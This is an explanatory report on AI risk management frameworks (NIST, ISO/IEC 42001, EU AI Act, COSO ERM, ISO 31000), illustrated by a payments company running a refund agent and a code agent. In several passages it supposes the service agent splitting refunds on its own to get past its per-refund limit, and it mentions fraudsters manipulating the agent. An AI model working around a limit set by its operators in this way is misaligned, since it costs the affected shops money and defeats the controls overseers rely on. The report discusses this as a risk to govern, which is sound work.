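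Setting such a level for society-wide harm is much harder, partly because the measurements are still under development. NIST opened a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for public comment on 24 November. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", and "uplift" means how much a model improves what people can do, for instance when someone with little training attempts a cyberattack. Before setting a threshold for dangerous uplift, researchers would need to agree on how to measure it.

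### Profiles: adapting the framework

A profile applies the framework to a particular technology, sector or use. The only one that NIST has finished for AI models of the current kind is the Generative AI Profile of 26 July 2024. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, counts more than two hundred suggested actions in it, each linked to one of the four functions. NIST organised it around twelve risks:

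- access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, when a model confidently presents false content
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenisation
- human-AI configuration, which includes relying on a system too much
- information integrity, which includes disinformation
- information security
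- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, which covers problems with bought-in parts

This list suits a company worried about what a chatbot might write better than one whose agent has access to money. A fraudster talking the service agent into a false refund would come under information security, but an agent discovering refund-splitting by itself doesn't clearly fit any category. NIST restricted the profile to risks that already had empirical evidence in 2024 and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. That was a defensible choice for a reference document, but it excludes many of the risks a company preparing for AGI would want to look up.

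Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have tried to fill this gap. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) wrote guidance on handling catastrophic risks under the framework while NIST was still drafting it. In November 2023, Barrett and several colleagues published a separate profile for general-purpose AI, mainly for developers. It uses NIST's instruction to stop as a reason to set thresholds for unacceptable risk under Map 1.5. Developers can act on the profile directly, and a deployer could use it to ask a supplier which thresholds the developer has set and what happens when a model reaches one. NIST did not write or adopt the Berkeley profile, so a company that follows it cannot claim to be following NIST on those points.

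NIST's own work for 2026 is mostly unfinished. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page concept note, announces a profile for critical infrastructure. Its examples include AI agents that respond to cyberattacks autonomously, with tested and verified guardrails. It also says the profile should address requirements such as predictable behaviour, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. US policy counts financial services as critical infrastructure, so the finished profile could be useful to the example company. For now, the note mainly invites readers to contribute ideas.

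There is no NIST profile for agents either. Dhiman mentions only a proposal from outside the agency. The closest official document is a draft that NIST (2026) released on 9 November, which classifies attacks on AI agents and possible defences. It should help the company's security staff describe how a fraudster might manipulate the service agent, but it does not cover who should approve the agent's powers. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) concerns another draft, on how to include technology risks, including those from AI, in a company's overall risk portfolio. KPMG (2026) describes a preliminary draft that would extend NIST's separate cybersecurity framework to AI.

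| Document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | Final since January 2023; NIST is revising it |
| Generative AI Profile | Final since July 2024 |
| Critical infrastructure profile | Concept note of April 2026; no draft yet |
| Cybersecurity profile for AI | Preliminary draft as of February 2026 |
| Guide to technology risk in the enterprise portfolio | Draft; comments close on 7 December |
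| Classification of attacks on AI systems and agents | Draft; comments close on 18 December |
| Practices for evaluating uplift | Draft of 24 November |
| Agent profile | Proposed outside NIST only |

NIST has also not settled who should do what in an emergency. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's summary of a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters still to be clarified. The example company's contract should therefore state how quickly the developer must report a dangerous fault.

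NIST is revising the framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, but the page gives no date and NIST has not released a version 2.0. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those changes could affect Govern 3, on workforce diversity, and perhaps Measure 2.12, on environmental impact, but they would not add guidance on more capable systems.

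NIST now uses "super intelligence" for the whole field of AI, so the phrase in a title does not mean that a document deals with systems beyond human ability. For example, *Super intelligence* (2017) is the agency's general page on AI. The page, last modified on 30 September 2026, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

### What following the framework is worth in law

The framework is voluntary, but it gained some legal weight when state legislatures began to mention it in AI laws. Many summaries greatly overstate how much of that weight remains.

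Colorado made the more ambitious promise. Its AI Act of 2024 would have required companies to guard against discrimination by high-risk AI systems. According to IRMI, a company could defend itself against the state attorney general if it met two conditions. It had to discover and cure the violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and it had to comply with both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. (The act also allowed for comparable frameworks.)

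That defence never took effect. Industry opposed the law from the start, and the AI developer X.AI sued to block it in April 2026, according to Levi and Ghaemmaghami's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). The federal government moved to join the suit, and the attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement. On 14 May the governor signed a narrower replacement, which drops the duty to run a risk management programme. The Colorado General Assembly's summary of the new act, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists duties on consumer notices, record-keeping and human review of decisions, which begin on 1 January 2027. The summary includes a 60-day period in which companies can correct violations, but no defence for following a framework.

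Texas does have a defence in force. The AI chapter of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) has applied to AI developers and deployers since 1 January 2026, and only the attorney general can enforce it. A company is not liable if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways. One is an internal review, which counts only if the company substantially complies with the latest Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk management framework for AI.

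Complying with the NIST framework is not enough to use the defence, because the company must also find the violation. If it finds the violation through testing or a customer complaint, it can use the defence without following any framework.

It is also unclear what "substantially complies" means for a document that offers suggestions. Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evolving AI Risk Management* that NIST gives no method for judging how closely an organisation follows the framework, which is one reason others have built maturity models on it. To rely on the Texas defence, a company would probably need dated records of which actions it chose, which it skipped and why.

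The defence covers only a narrow set of claims. Most of the Texas prohibitions require intent, such as the intent to encourage crime or to discriminate unlawfully. If the example company's agent splits refunds that nobody wanted it to split, the company has probably not broken this law and would not need the defence. The shops that lost money could still sue over their contracts, and the Texas defence would not apply to those claims. Penalties under the chapter range from $10,000 for a curable violation to $200,000 for an incurable one, plus up to $40,000 a day if the violation continues. For a large company, these sums are small compared with the losses that AGI-class risk could cause.

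The records may be more useful than the defence. After a complaint, the Texas attorney general can ask a company for its AI system's performance metrics and known limitations and for a description of its monitoring. A company that has worked through Map and Measure would have most of this on file. Banks may ask for similar evidence. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, gave its examiners a framework for assessing how banks use AI, including in payments, vendor risk and independent checks. A bank that expects such questions is likely to pass them on to a payments firm it works with. Because NIST issues no certificates, the example company would have to answer from its own files.

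## How ISO/IEC 42001 turns AI policy into a management system

A bank that asks how the example company controls its agents may want more than the company's own files, and with ISO/IEC 42001 the company can also show a certificate. Unlike NIST's optional outcomes, the standard's main clauses are requirements, worded with "shall". They apply to any organisation that provides or uses AI, so the example company can conform without training its own model. National editions such as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduce the international text unchanged.

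The requirements follow the plan-do-check-act cycle. A company plans how to handle its AI, carries out the plan, checks the results, corrects what went wrong, and starts again. Dhiman notes that ISO's standards for information security and quality share this cycle and the same clause structure. A payments firm certified for information security probably already has internal auditors and a record-keeping system, and it can extend both to its AI agents.

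### What clauses 4 to 10 produce

The first three clauses contain only the scope, references and definitions. The requirements begin at Clause 4.

| Clause | Stage | What the company must do | What comes out of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Plan | Identify the issues and people that matter to its AI, and decide which activities the system covers | A written scope |
| 5. Leadership | Plan | Set direction from the top and assign responsibilities | An AI policy; people who answer for the system and report on it |
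| 6. Planning | Plan | Set risk criteria, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, set objectives | A treatment plan, a statement of applicability and a decision to accept the remaining risk |
| 7. Support | Do | Provide resources, competent staff and a way to control documents | Evidence of competence; up-to-date records |
| 8. Operation | Do | Run the controls, repeat the assessments, manage changes and suppliers | The results of each assessment and treatment |
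| 9. Performance evaluation | Check | Monitor the system, audit it internally and review it at the top | Audit results; decisions about what to change |
| 10. Improvement | Act | Correct failures and deal with their causes | A record of each failure and the response |

Anyone who relies on a certificate should read its scope first. The example company could include both agents in the scope or only the service agent. If it left out the code agent, it could truthfully advertise a certified AI management system even though the certificate didn't cover the agent that approves payment code.

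Clause 4 also requires the company to decide whether climate change is relevant to its AI. It has no similar requirement for the pace of AI progress, although a note suggests considering competitors and trends in AI products.

The company makes most of its decisions under Clause 6. It first sets criteria for which risks are acceptable, such as the example company's limit of $2,000 a month in mistaken refunds. It then assesses how each risk could affect the company, individuals and society, estimates the likelihood where it can, and compares the result with the criteria. (ISO/IEC 23894 gives more detailed guidance on managing AI risk.) For risks that need a response, the company chooses controls and writes a treatment plan. Designated managers must approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.

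Clause 9 requires internal auditors to check whether the company follows both the standard and its own rules. Top management then reviews whether the system still suits the company. Clause 10 applies when something fails to meet a requirement. If the service agent splits a refund to get around its limit, the company must contain the problem and deal with the consequences. It must also look for the cause and consider whether the same thing could happen elsewhere, for example because another payment limit applies to each transfer but not to the day's total. Later it must check that the fix worked.

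### The controls in Annex A

Annex A lists 38 controls under nine headings, including policies, staffing, data, suppliers and the life cycle of an AI system. Most call for the company to define, document or set up something. For example, A.3.3 calls for a way to report concerns about the company's role with an AI system, and A.6.2.8 calls for event logs at least while the system is in use.

A company does not have to adopt all 38. It works out which controls its risks require, compares them with Annex A in case it has forgotten any, and adds its own where the list falls short. The result is the statement of applicability, which records the necessary controls and the reasons for including or excluding each one. Part of the example company's statement might look like this:

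| Control | Included? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.8, event logs | Yes | Refund-splitting shows up only when someone compares several refunds |
| A.7.2, data for developing AI | No | The company does not train or fine-tune models |
| A.7.4, data quality | Yes | The service agent relies on order records, and a wrong record can cause a wrong refund |
| A.10.3, suppliers | Yes | Both agents run on another company's model |
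| Daily refund cap in the payment system | Yes, the company's own | The limit on each refund does not limit the daily total |
| Tested fallback model for each agent | Yes, the company's own | The developer or a government could withdraw the model without notice |

The stated reasons matter because they let an auditor spot when an exclusion is no longer sound. The exclusion of A.7.2, for example, is sound today but would stop being so if the company began training the agent on its own refund records.

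The last two rows probably protect the company most, and it had to write both itself. None of the 38 controls limits what an agent can do, provides for the loss of a supplier or requires a way to switch a system off. Annex B, which gives guidance on each control, mentions rollback plans and turning off features, but only as examples of what technical documentation can include. A company must consider this guidance but doesn't have to explain in the statement why it left any of it out. The standard states that its list of controls is not exhaustive. A company that uses only the listed controls can document an agent well and still leave it able to empty an account.

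Some of the guidance is also dated. Its examples of tasks for an AI system include classification, ranking and clustering, which describe a fraud filter better than an agent that issues refunds. Annex C lists seven sources of AI risk, including the level of automation and immature technology, but it omits a sharp rise in what a model can do.

Under the supplier guidance, a company should require its supplier to correct a component that doesn't perform as intended. This depends on the customer having some power over the supplier. A carmaker can demand a correction from its sensor supplier, but a mid-sized payments company has little hope of getting a frontier developer to retrain a model. In practice, it can report the fault, restrict the agent or change suppliers.

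### Assessing the effect on other people

The risk assessment includes the company's own losses. Clause 6.1.4 adds an AI system impact assessment, which covers only consequences for individuals, groups and societies. For the example company, those affected would include the shops that pay for mistaken refunds and the shoppers whose requests the agent refuses. If the agent turned down people who wrote poor English more often than others, the company might lose no money and never notice the problem on a register that rates risks in dollars. The company has to consider the impact assessment's findings in its risk assessment.

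In May 2025 ISO and IEC published a companion standard on assessing the impacts of AI systems, ISO/IEC 42005. It is guidance, so companies can choose how much of it to use. It covers who should carry out and approve an assessment, how to record benefits as well as harms, and how to set thresholds for "sensitive uses", meaning uses that could seriously harm people. It also includes a template.

The final draft, which ISO/IEC circulated in January 2025, is more specific than ISO/IEC 42001 about when to reassess. It lists triggers such as changes in a system's performance, operating environment or users, and advises companies to finish the new assessment before they make the change. A company may use a short preliminary assessment to decide which systems need a full one, provided it documents what counts as "high-risk". This saves work, but a company that sorted its systems only once could miss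 an agent that stopped being low-risk when its underlying model was replaced.

An agent that discovers refund-splitting by itself is hard to classify in such an assessment. The draft defines foreseeable misuse as something that follows from the predictable behaviour of intended users, and here no user has done anything wrong. The company would have to record refund-splitting as a system failure, which the companion standard also covers, but it can do so only if somebody has thought of it as a possible failure.

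### What should happen when a much stronger model arrives

Suppose the developer releases a model that is far better at planning and at finding software flaws, and the example company wants it for both agents. The head of operations should first record the release as a change in the company's context under Clause 4.1, even if the company doesn't buy the model, because fraudsters can use it too. The partner bank may also expect new safeguards, and Clause 4.2 covers such expectations.

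Clause 8.2 then calls for a new risk assessment. The 300 failed attempts to talk the agent into splitting a refund tested the old model, so the testers have to start again. Staff also reassess outside threats, because a criminal using the new model may find flaws in the payment code that the old code agent approved months ago. Under Clause 8.4, they also repeat the impact assessment before the switch.

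Next, the company revises its controls. If refunds come to about $15,000 on a normal day, it could lower the daily cap from $60,000 to $20,000 for the first month to limit the damage from any trick the testers missed. Engineers could also manually review every change to code that moves money. The company adds these measures to the statement of applicability, and an executive approves the new treatment plan and the remaining risk. The agents move to the new model only after it passes its tests.

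A month later, top management reviews the monitoring results, complaints and any failures. It might raise the cap again, keep the manual checks or leave the code agent on the old model. It should also ask whether the $2,000 monthly limit still makes sense, because the company set it for a less capable agent.

The clauses are less suited to a model that changes without warning. Clause 8.2, on risk assessments, covers significant changes that "are proposed or occur", but Clause 8.4, on impact assessments, mentions only changes that are "proposed to occur". On a literal reading, if the developer replaces the model without notice, the company must reassess the risk but can leave the impact assessment until its next planned date. The company would do better to fix the model version in its settings where the developer allows this, so that every change has to be proposed first.

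### Where the standard sets no deadline

Companies must repeat their risk assessments, impact assessments, internal audits and management reviews at "planned intervals", which each company sets for itself. If top management held its review every January and a far stronger model was released in February, it could wait eleven months to discuss the model without obviously breaking Clause 9.3. Risk assessments must take place at planned intervals *or* when significant changes occur, and the standard does not define "significant". An auditor would probably expect assessments in both cases, but a company could argue that its annual assessment was enough.

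Clause 10 sets no time limit for correcting a failure either. This flexibility suits a standard that has to work for hospitals and food producers as well as payments firms, but it is less suited to frontier models. In June 2026 customers saw Fable 5 released, withdrawn and restored within 22 days, and all of that could easily happen between two quarterly reviews.

A company can fix much of this by setting its own deadlines. The example company could require a new risk assessment within five working days of any major model release, and forbid either agent to change models before the assessment is complete. Clause 9.2 requires internal audits against the company's own requirements as well as the standard's, so the company would have to record and correct a missed deadline as a failure. However, the standard gives a company no reason to choose a deadline of five days rather than fifty.

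### How the standard compares with NIST's framework

Dhiman reconciles the two documents with the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, by sorting all three into eight areas of governance. Arranged by NIST function, the main matches are:

| NIST function | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Clauses 4 and 5; controls on governance | Quality management (Article 17) |
| Govern, on human oversight | "Annex A oversight controls" | Human oversight (Article 14) |
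| Map and Measure | Clause 6.1; impact assessment; controls on data | Risk management (Article 9); data governance (Article 10) |
| Manage | Clauses 9 and 10 | Monitoring after sale; incident reporting (Articles 72 and 73) |

Some of these matches are loose. None of the 38 controls in Annex A mentions human oversight, which appears only in the guidance in Annex B. Manage also overlaps with Clauses 6.1.3 and 8.3, where a company chooses and carries out its response to a risk. Dhiman warns that one activity often corresponds to several others, and that tables like this can make the documents look interchangeable when they are not.

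NIST's framework is stronger than ISO/IEC 42001 on emergencies. It includes an instruction to stop, which ISO/IEC 42001 lacks, and also covers contingency plans, deactivation and risks that a company cannot measure. The example company's fallback model and its plan for switching off the agent at two in the morning both follow more directly from NIST's framework.

ISO/IEC 42001 is better at making sure somebody does the work. A company can skip a NIST subcategory without telling anyone, but it must justify leaving out an ISO control. Managers have to accept the remaining risk, auditors have to check the work, and the company has to document how it responds to failures. Dhiman suggests using the ISO standard as the overall structure, the NIST functions as the method for handling risk, and the Act as the legal minimum. This seems sensible for a company that can afford it, although nobody has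 tested his scheme in a long-term field study. A small firm could get much of the benefit by following ISO/IEC 42001 and adding NIST's emergency measures to its statement of applicability.

### What conformity proves

Under ISO/IEC 42001, each company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the auditor checks whether the company applies them. The standard does not set a level of safety. A rival payments firm could limit mistaken refunds to $2 million a month, have a manager accept the risk, and conform just as well as the example company with its $2,000 limit, as long as it broke no law or contract. According to the standard's introduction, a conforming organisation "can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability", which is a weaker claim than that its AI is safe.

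Defenders of management standards can reply that companies often take on risks without deciding to, as when an engineer switches models in a settings file. A working management system makes this harder because the change needs an assessment and a manager's approval, and an auditor may later ask to see both. A duty to reassess risks also still applies as AI changes, whereas a safety limit written for the chatbots of 2023 would be little use for the agents of late 2026.

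The reply is persuasive about neglect but less so about bad judgement, which matters more with AGI-class risk because companies have so little evidence to judge by. If the example company underestimates how often its code agent will approve a dangerous flaw, the management system will make sure that the company documents the estimate, has it approved and reviews it on schedule, but these steps may not correct it. Conformity is therefore decent evidence that a company will notice and discuss a new model, but not that it will reach the right decision.

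### Why a certificate does not satisfy the EU AI Act

The Act regulates individual AI systems according to their intended purpose, and a company's duties depend on whether it provides, imports, distributes or uses the system. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI. Dhiman calls treating the certificate as proof of legal compliance "a category error with liability consequences". He gives credit scoring of individuals as an example of a high-risk system under the Act. If the example company used AI to score the creditworthiness of individual shopkeepers in the EU, it could have a certified procedure for planning human oversight and still build a scoring system that no employee could overrule.

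The legal category can also differ from the company's own rating. The Act lists credit scoring as high-risk, even if the company's tests find few errors. The refund agent may not be listed, although it could lose far more money. Dhiman advises companies to record both judgements and not let one override the other.

The EU AI Act has its own process for using standards to show compliance. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that it asks the European standards bodies to write a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard is then "harmonised". According to the Commission's request for the standards, high-risk systems that conform to a harmonised standard are presumed to meet only those requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act that the standard covers.

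After Dhiman wrote his paper, EN 18286 became the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI. It covers quality management systems for organisations that provide AI systems, and it took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first in a wider set of standards. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could probably reuse many of its records for EN 18286, but would need to check them against the European text.

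EN 18286 covers quality management under Article 17. It leaves the requirements for the AI system itself, such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy, to other standards. Those requirements are in Articles 9 to 15. The standard for risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was still a draft for consultation in May. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman asked the Commission on 27 November to make the drafting process more transparent.

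The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. One reason the EU gave was that late standards, along with delays in setting up national authorities and procedures, had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Listed uses such as credit scoring now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws has until 2 August 2028.

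Despite the partial postponement, enforcement of the Act and new transparency rules began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). If the example company has customers in the EU, it should already be checking whether its service agent tells them they are dealing with an AI system. The guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 recommends the same notice, but a company can omit it and keep its certificate.

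## How COSO ERM and ISO 31000 rate and report a risk

Besides AI, the example company's managers have to deal with card fraud, lawsuits and the chance of a flood in the server room, and its board may have half an hour a quarter for all of these risks. Enterprise risk management (ERM) is meant to give the company a way to rank them against each other, such as a faulty refund agent against a lawsuit. Neither the NIST framework nor ISO/IEC 42001 does this. The two best-known guides to ERM are ISO 31000 and COSO ERM.

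### Risk as an effect on objectives

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the current edition of ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any departure from what the company expected, good or bad. If the example company aims to settle every refund within a day, uncertainty about its service agent could make it miss that target or beat it. The same event can also pose different risks to different companies. A day without a code agent is a serious problem for a firm that has promised a new feature by Friday, but hardly matters to one with no release planned.

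ISO sets out one process for every kind of risk:

1. Scope, context and criteria: the company decides which activity to examine, how much risk it may take and how it will measure that risk.
2. Identification: staff describe what could help or hinder the objectives, whether or not the company controls the source.
3. Analysis: they estimate the consequences and the likelihood, and consider how well existing controls work.
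4. Evaluation: they compare the result with the criteria and decide whether to act.
5. Treatment: they choose a response, carry it out and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they try something else.
6. Monitoring and review: they keep checking the risk and the process, at every stage.

Staff consult the people affected and keep records throughout the process. It allows some responses beyond the four that NIST lists. At the evaluation step, a company may reconsider the objective. The example company could drop its one-day target if the only way to meet it was to let the agent work unsupervised. A company may also take on more risk to pursue an opportunity.

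ISO is revising ISO 31000 but has not yet replaced the 2018 edition. Work began in October 2024, according to the *Risk management* page of DIN, the German standards body. The *Risk management* page of ISS, the Serbian standards body, shows that the comment period on a committee draft had closed by 1 March 2026. National bodies still have to vote on a later draft, so the new edition will probably not appear before 2027.

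### Rating a mistaken refund

ISO leaves each company to define its own scales for likelihood and impact. Many companies use five points for each. The example company's scales might look like this:

| Score | Likelihood | Impact each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than once in 25 years | Under $1,000 |
| 2 | Once in 5 to 25 years | $1,000 to $10,000 |
| 3 | Once in 1 to 5 years | $10,000 to $100,000 |
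| 4 | Several times a year | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 5 | Most months | Over $1 million |

One ordinary AI risk is that the service agent misreads an order and refunds money that the shop does not owe. Suppose the agent issues 15,000 refunds a month, averaging $30, for a total of $450,000. Staff recheck 1,000 of them and find 10 errors. If the wrong refunds also average $30, a 1% error rate costs $4,500 a month, more than twice the company's limit of $2,000. Given the sample size, the true rate is probably between about 0.5% and 1.8%. Even at 0.5%, the errors would cost $2,250 a month, still over the limit.

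The register entry therefore reads "mistaken refunds exceed $2,000 in a month". This happens most months, which scores 5 for likelihood, and costs between $1,000 and $10,000, which scores 2 for impact. Multiplying the two gives 10, which risk managers call the inherent risk, meaning the risk before controls. Strictly, this score already reflects one control, the $100 limit on each refund, but it would be foolish to remove the limit just to measure the risk without it.

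The company then adds a control to its payment system that compares each refund with the order and blocks any refund that exceeds what the customer paid or repeats an earlier one. Over the next three months, staff recheck 3,000 refunds and find six mistakes, a rate of 0.2%. At that rate, the company expects about 30 mistakes a month, totaling about $900. It would take 67 mistakes in a month to exceed the company's limit. Staff lower the likelihood to 2 and leave the impact at 2, so the score falls to 4. This is the score for the residual risk, the risk that remains after controls.

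The method works well here because refunds are frequent and each mistake is small. Three months of checks narrow the error rate to between about 0.07% and 0.44%, and even at the higher rate, mistakes would cost just under $2,000 a month. One mistake doesn't usually cause the next, so the company can use the average to make a reasonable estimate of the total. It can also measure the error rate before and after it adds the control. All this depends on the agent staying the same for the whole quarter. If the developer had replaced the model in the sixth week, the sample would have mixed two error rates, and the result might have been wrong for both versions of the agent.

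### From the score to the board

A heat map is a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other, coloured by score. The colours usually determine who hears about a risk. At the example company, the risk's owner handles green risks, which score up to 5. The head of operations must approve a plan for amber risks, which score 6 to 12. Red risks, which score 15 or more, go to the board. The new control moved mistaken refunds from amber to green.

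The code agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of letting through a $200 million theft. That risk scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, which multiply to 5, a green rating. The board might therefore never hear of a theft that could destroy the company, while the head of operations writes a plan for a $4,500-a-month problem.

This result is consistent with the expected losses, since the mistaken refunds cost $54,000 a year before the new control and the theft's expected loss is $20,000. *From Guidance to Action* (Luttenton, Samp and Stone, 2026), a paper that COSO commissioned, explains that multiplying likelihood by impact approximates the expected loss, while many board decisions depend on extreme outcomes and on how quickly conditions can change. The example company could fix the worst of this problem with a rule that every risk with an impact of 5 goes to the board, however unlikely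 it is. Luttenton and colleagues would go further and replace the score with two scenarios, one of them a serious disruption, and a note on what would widen the range of outcomes.

People can also bargain over scores. Luttenton and colleagues describe leaders who negotiate likelihood and impact to move a risk out of the red corner, because nobody wants to own a high score. If the head of engineering persuades colleagues to lower a likelihood from 3 to 2 without any change to the code, a risk with an impact of 5 drops from 15 to 10 and goes to the head of operations instead of the board.

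### Risk appetite, the portfolio and substantial change

ISO's process runs from identifying a risk to treating it. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) starts earlier, with the company's choice of strategy, and groups its twenty principles into five components.

| Component | Principles | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and culture | 1–5 | Board oversight, operating structures, desired culture, core values, capable staff |
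| Strategy and objective-setting | 6–9 | Business context, risk appetite, alternative strategies, business objectives |
| Performance | 10–14 | Identifying risks, assessing severity, setting priorities, responding, taking a portfolio view |
| Review and revision | 15–17 | Substantial change, reviewing risk and performance, improving ERM |
| Information, communication and reporting | 18–20 | Information systems, communicating about risk, reporting on risk, culture and performance |

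Most of ISO 31000's process corresponds to the performance component of COSO ERM. For a company preparing for AGI, the most useful additions in COSO ERM are probably principles 7 (defining risk appetite), 14 (developing a portfolio view of risk) and 15 (assessing substantial change).

COSO's Principle 7 concerns risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk a company is willing to accept in pursuit of its objectives. COSO expects the board to review and challenge the appetite that management proposes. Companies can combine a risk appetite with ISO's definition of risk, as Rio Tinto's *Risk management standard* does.

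According to COSO's full framework, as Luttenton and colleagues quote it, appetite guides decisions "rather than specifying a limit". A board could therefore approve a statement like "we have a low appetite for AI errors", which wouldn't help the night supervisor decide what to do. Luttenton and colleagues want companies to turn appetite into thresholds with agreed actions, and to treat the first thresholds as guesses that they can revise. The example company could decide that when mistaken refunds reach $1,500 in a month, staff will approve every refund above $50, and that at $2,000, the agent will no longer be able to issue refunds. Luttenton and colleagues suggest testing whether a leader can apply such a rule to a real decision in under a minute.

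Principle 14 calls for a portfolio view, in which the company considers all its risks together. Suppose the heads of service and engineering each estimate a 1 in 20 chance that their agent will suffer a long outage next year. If the agents ran on unrelated models, the chance of both outages would be about 1 in 400. But they run on the same model, so the chance is closer to 1 in 20, and the outages would probably start on the same day. Both estimates are sound, but neither shows this shared risk. The managers may also be counting on the same few engineers to help.

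Under Principle 15, the company should identify and assess changes that may substantially affect its strategy and objectives. A much stronger frontier model would surely qualify, but as with "significant" changes in ISO/IEC 42001, the company has to decide what counts. The full framework also encourages companies to set triggers for reassessing a risk's severity. The example company could list as triggers a new model version, a new power for either agent, and a published report of a similar agent failing elsewhere. Luttenton and colleagues argue that annual strategy cycles and quarterly risk reports are no longer enough, partly because of AI.

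### Versions for AI

In February 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 23894, which applies the general method to AI. It keeps the principles, framework and process of ISO 31000 and adds guidance specific to AI. Its annexes list objectives that a company might otherwise forget, such as fairness and transparency, and link the risk process to the stages of an AI system's life. But it lists the same seven sources of risk as Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001, so it also doesn't cover sudden gains in capability.

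COSO's 2017 framework mentions AI mainly as a technology that would help companies find patterns in their risk data. *Considering Recent COSO Guidance*, an article for accountants, describes a 2021 COSO paper by three Deloitte authors on how companies can use the ERM framework when adopting AI.

COSO's newer AI guidance, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, 2026), is based on COSO's 2013 internal control framework rather than ERM. That framework helps a company make sure that its operations, reporting and compliance work as intended, while ERM also covers the choice of strategy. The new guidance is therefore more useful for controlling a refund agent than for deciding how far the business should depend on AI, although it advises companies to consider whether simpler software would do the job.

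Emett recommends that staff keep "living" risk registers, which they update whenever a model or its configuration changes, and that they reassess risks before any change affects operations, including changes a vendor makes. In one of Emett's examples, an AI agent matches accounting records and may post an entry only when its confidence exceeds a tested threshold. Several people must approve any change to that threshold, and staff check a sample of entries afterwards. The example company could use the same arrangement for its $100 refund limit. It would still need its supplier to announce changes in advance, and Emett notes that models can change without visible notice.

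### Whether ERM improves results

The best-known evidence on the value of ERM is *The Value of Enterprise Risk Management* (Hoyt and Liebenberg, 2011), which found that US insurers with ERM programmes were worth roughly 20% more than those without. It measured value with Tobin's Q, the market value of a company's assets divided by the cost of replacing them.

Hoyt and Liebenberg describe their study's design in a later summary, *Evidence of the Value of Enterprise Risk Management* (2015). They searched company filings and news reports on 117 listed insurers for signs of ERM, and found 23 that adopted it between 1998 and 2005. Companies that adopt ERM may differ from others in ways that also affect their value, so the study used two linked equations. One estimated which insurers would adopt ERM, based on features such as size and debt, and the other estimated the effect of adoption on value.

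The result depends heavily on that adjustment. Merriman reports in a synopsis, also called *The Value of Enterprise Risk Management*, that the raw difference in value was only about 4%. A larger figure after adjustment is plausible, since adopters tended to be bigger and Hoyt and Liebenberg expected bigger insurers to have a lower Q. But only about 60 of the 687 yearly observations came from insurers with ERM. The search also couldn't show whether an insurer's programme was any good, only that it had one.

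Farrell and Gallagher (2015), in *The Valuation Implications of Enterprise Risk Management Maturity*, examined how well developed companies' ERM was. Ayers (2014), in *Strong ERM programs mean higher market value, study shows*, reported that companies with mature programmes had market values 25% higher. The research involved RIMS, a society for risk managers, which has an interest in a favourable result. Good management may also explain both the mature ERM and the higher market values.

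A company preparing for AGI wants to know whether ERM prevents disasters. Market value measures this only indirectly, because investors can value a company highly shortly before a disaster. Hoyt and Liebenberg's data on ERM adoption end in 2005, three years before the worst of the financial crisis.

Many of the banks that failed or needed rescuing in 2008 had risk committees, risk reports and statements of risk appetite. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in a 2009 essay, "The Risk Management of Nothing", that ERM was part of the intellectual failure behind the crisis. He thought ERM treated risk appetite too much like a thermostat setting, as if a company had one fixed target and only needed to measure and adjust. In practice, appetite comes out of arguments between people with different values and incentives. Power also thought ERM favoured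 whatever left an audit trail, so companies could prove they had followed a process without understanding the danger.

Power's third criticism was that ERM is limited to the individual company, while the crisis spread through the connections between companies. COSO's portfolio view doesn't solve this, because it combines only the risks of a single company. Power preferred business continuity planning, in which a company starts from its dependence on others and plans how it would keep working if they failed. The example company's fallback for a withdrawn model follows the same reasoning.

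Power argues his case without measuring outcomes, so his essay can't show that banks with ERM did worse than similar banks without it. Some of COSO's own evidence supports him, though. In the survey that Luttenton and colleagues report, 54% of ERM programmes were most commonly seen as a compliance or assurance function, and only 7% were fully integrated into strategy decisions. The respondents were risk leaders and practitioners, so unsurprisingly 98% wanted ERM to have a more strategic role. The 7% is more convincing because it reflects badly on their own work. Only 20% reported high psychological safety in leadership discussions, which would help explain the bargaining over scores.

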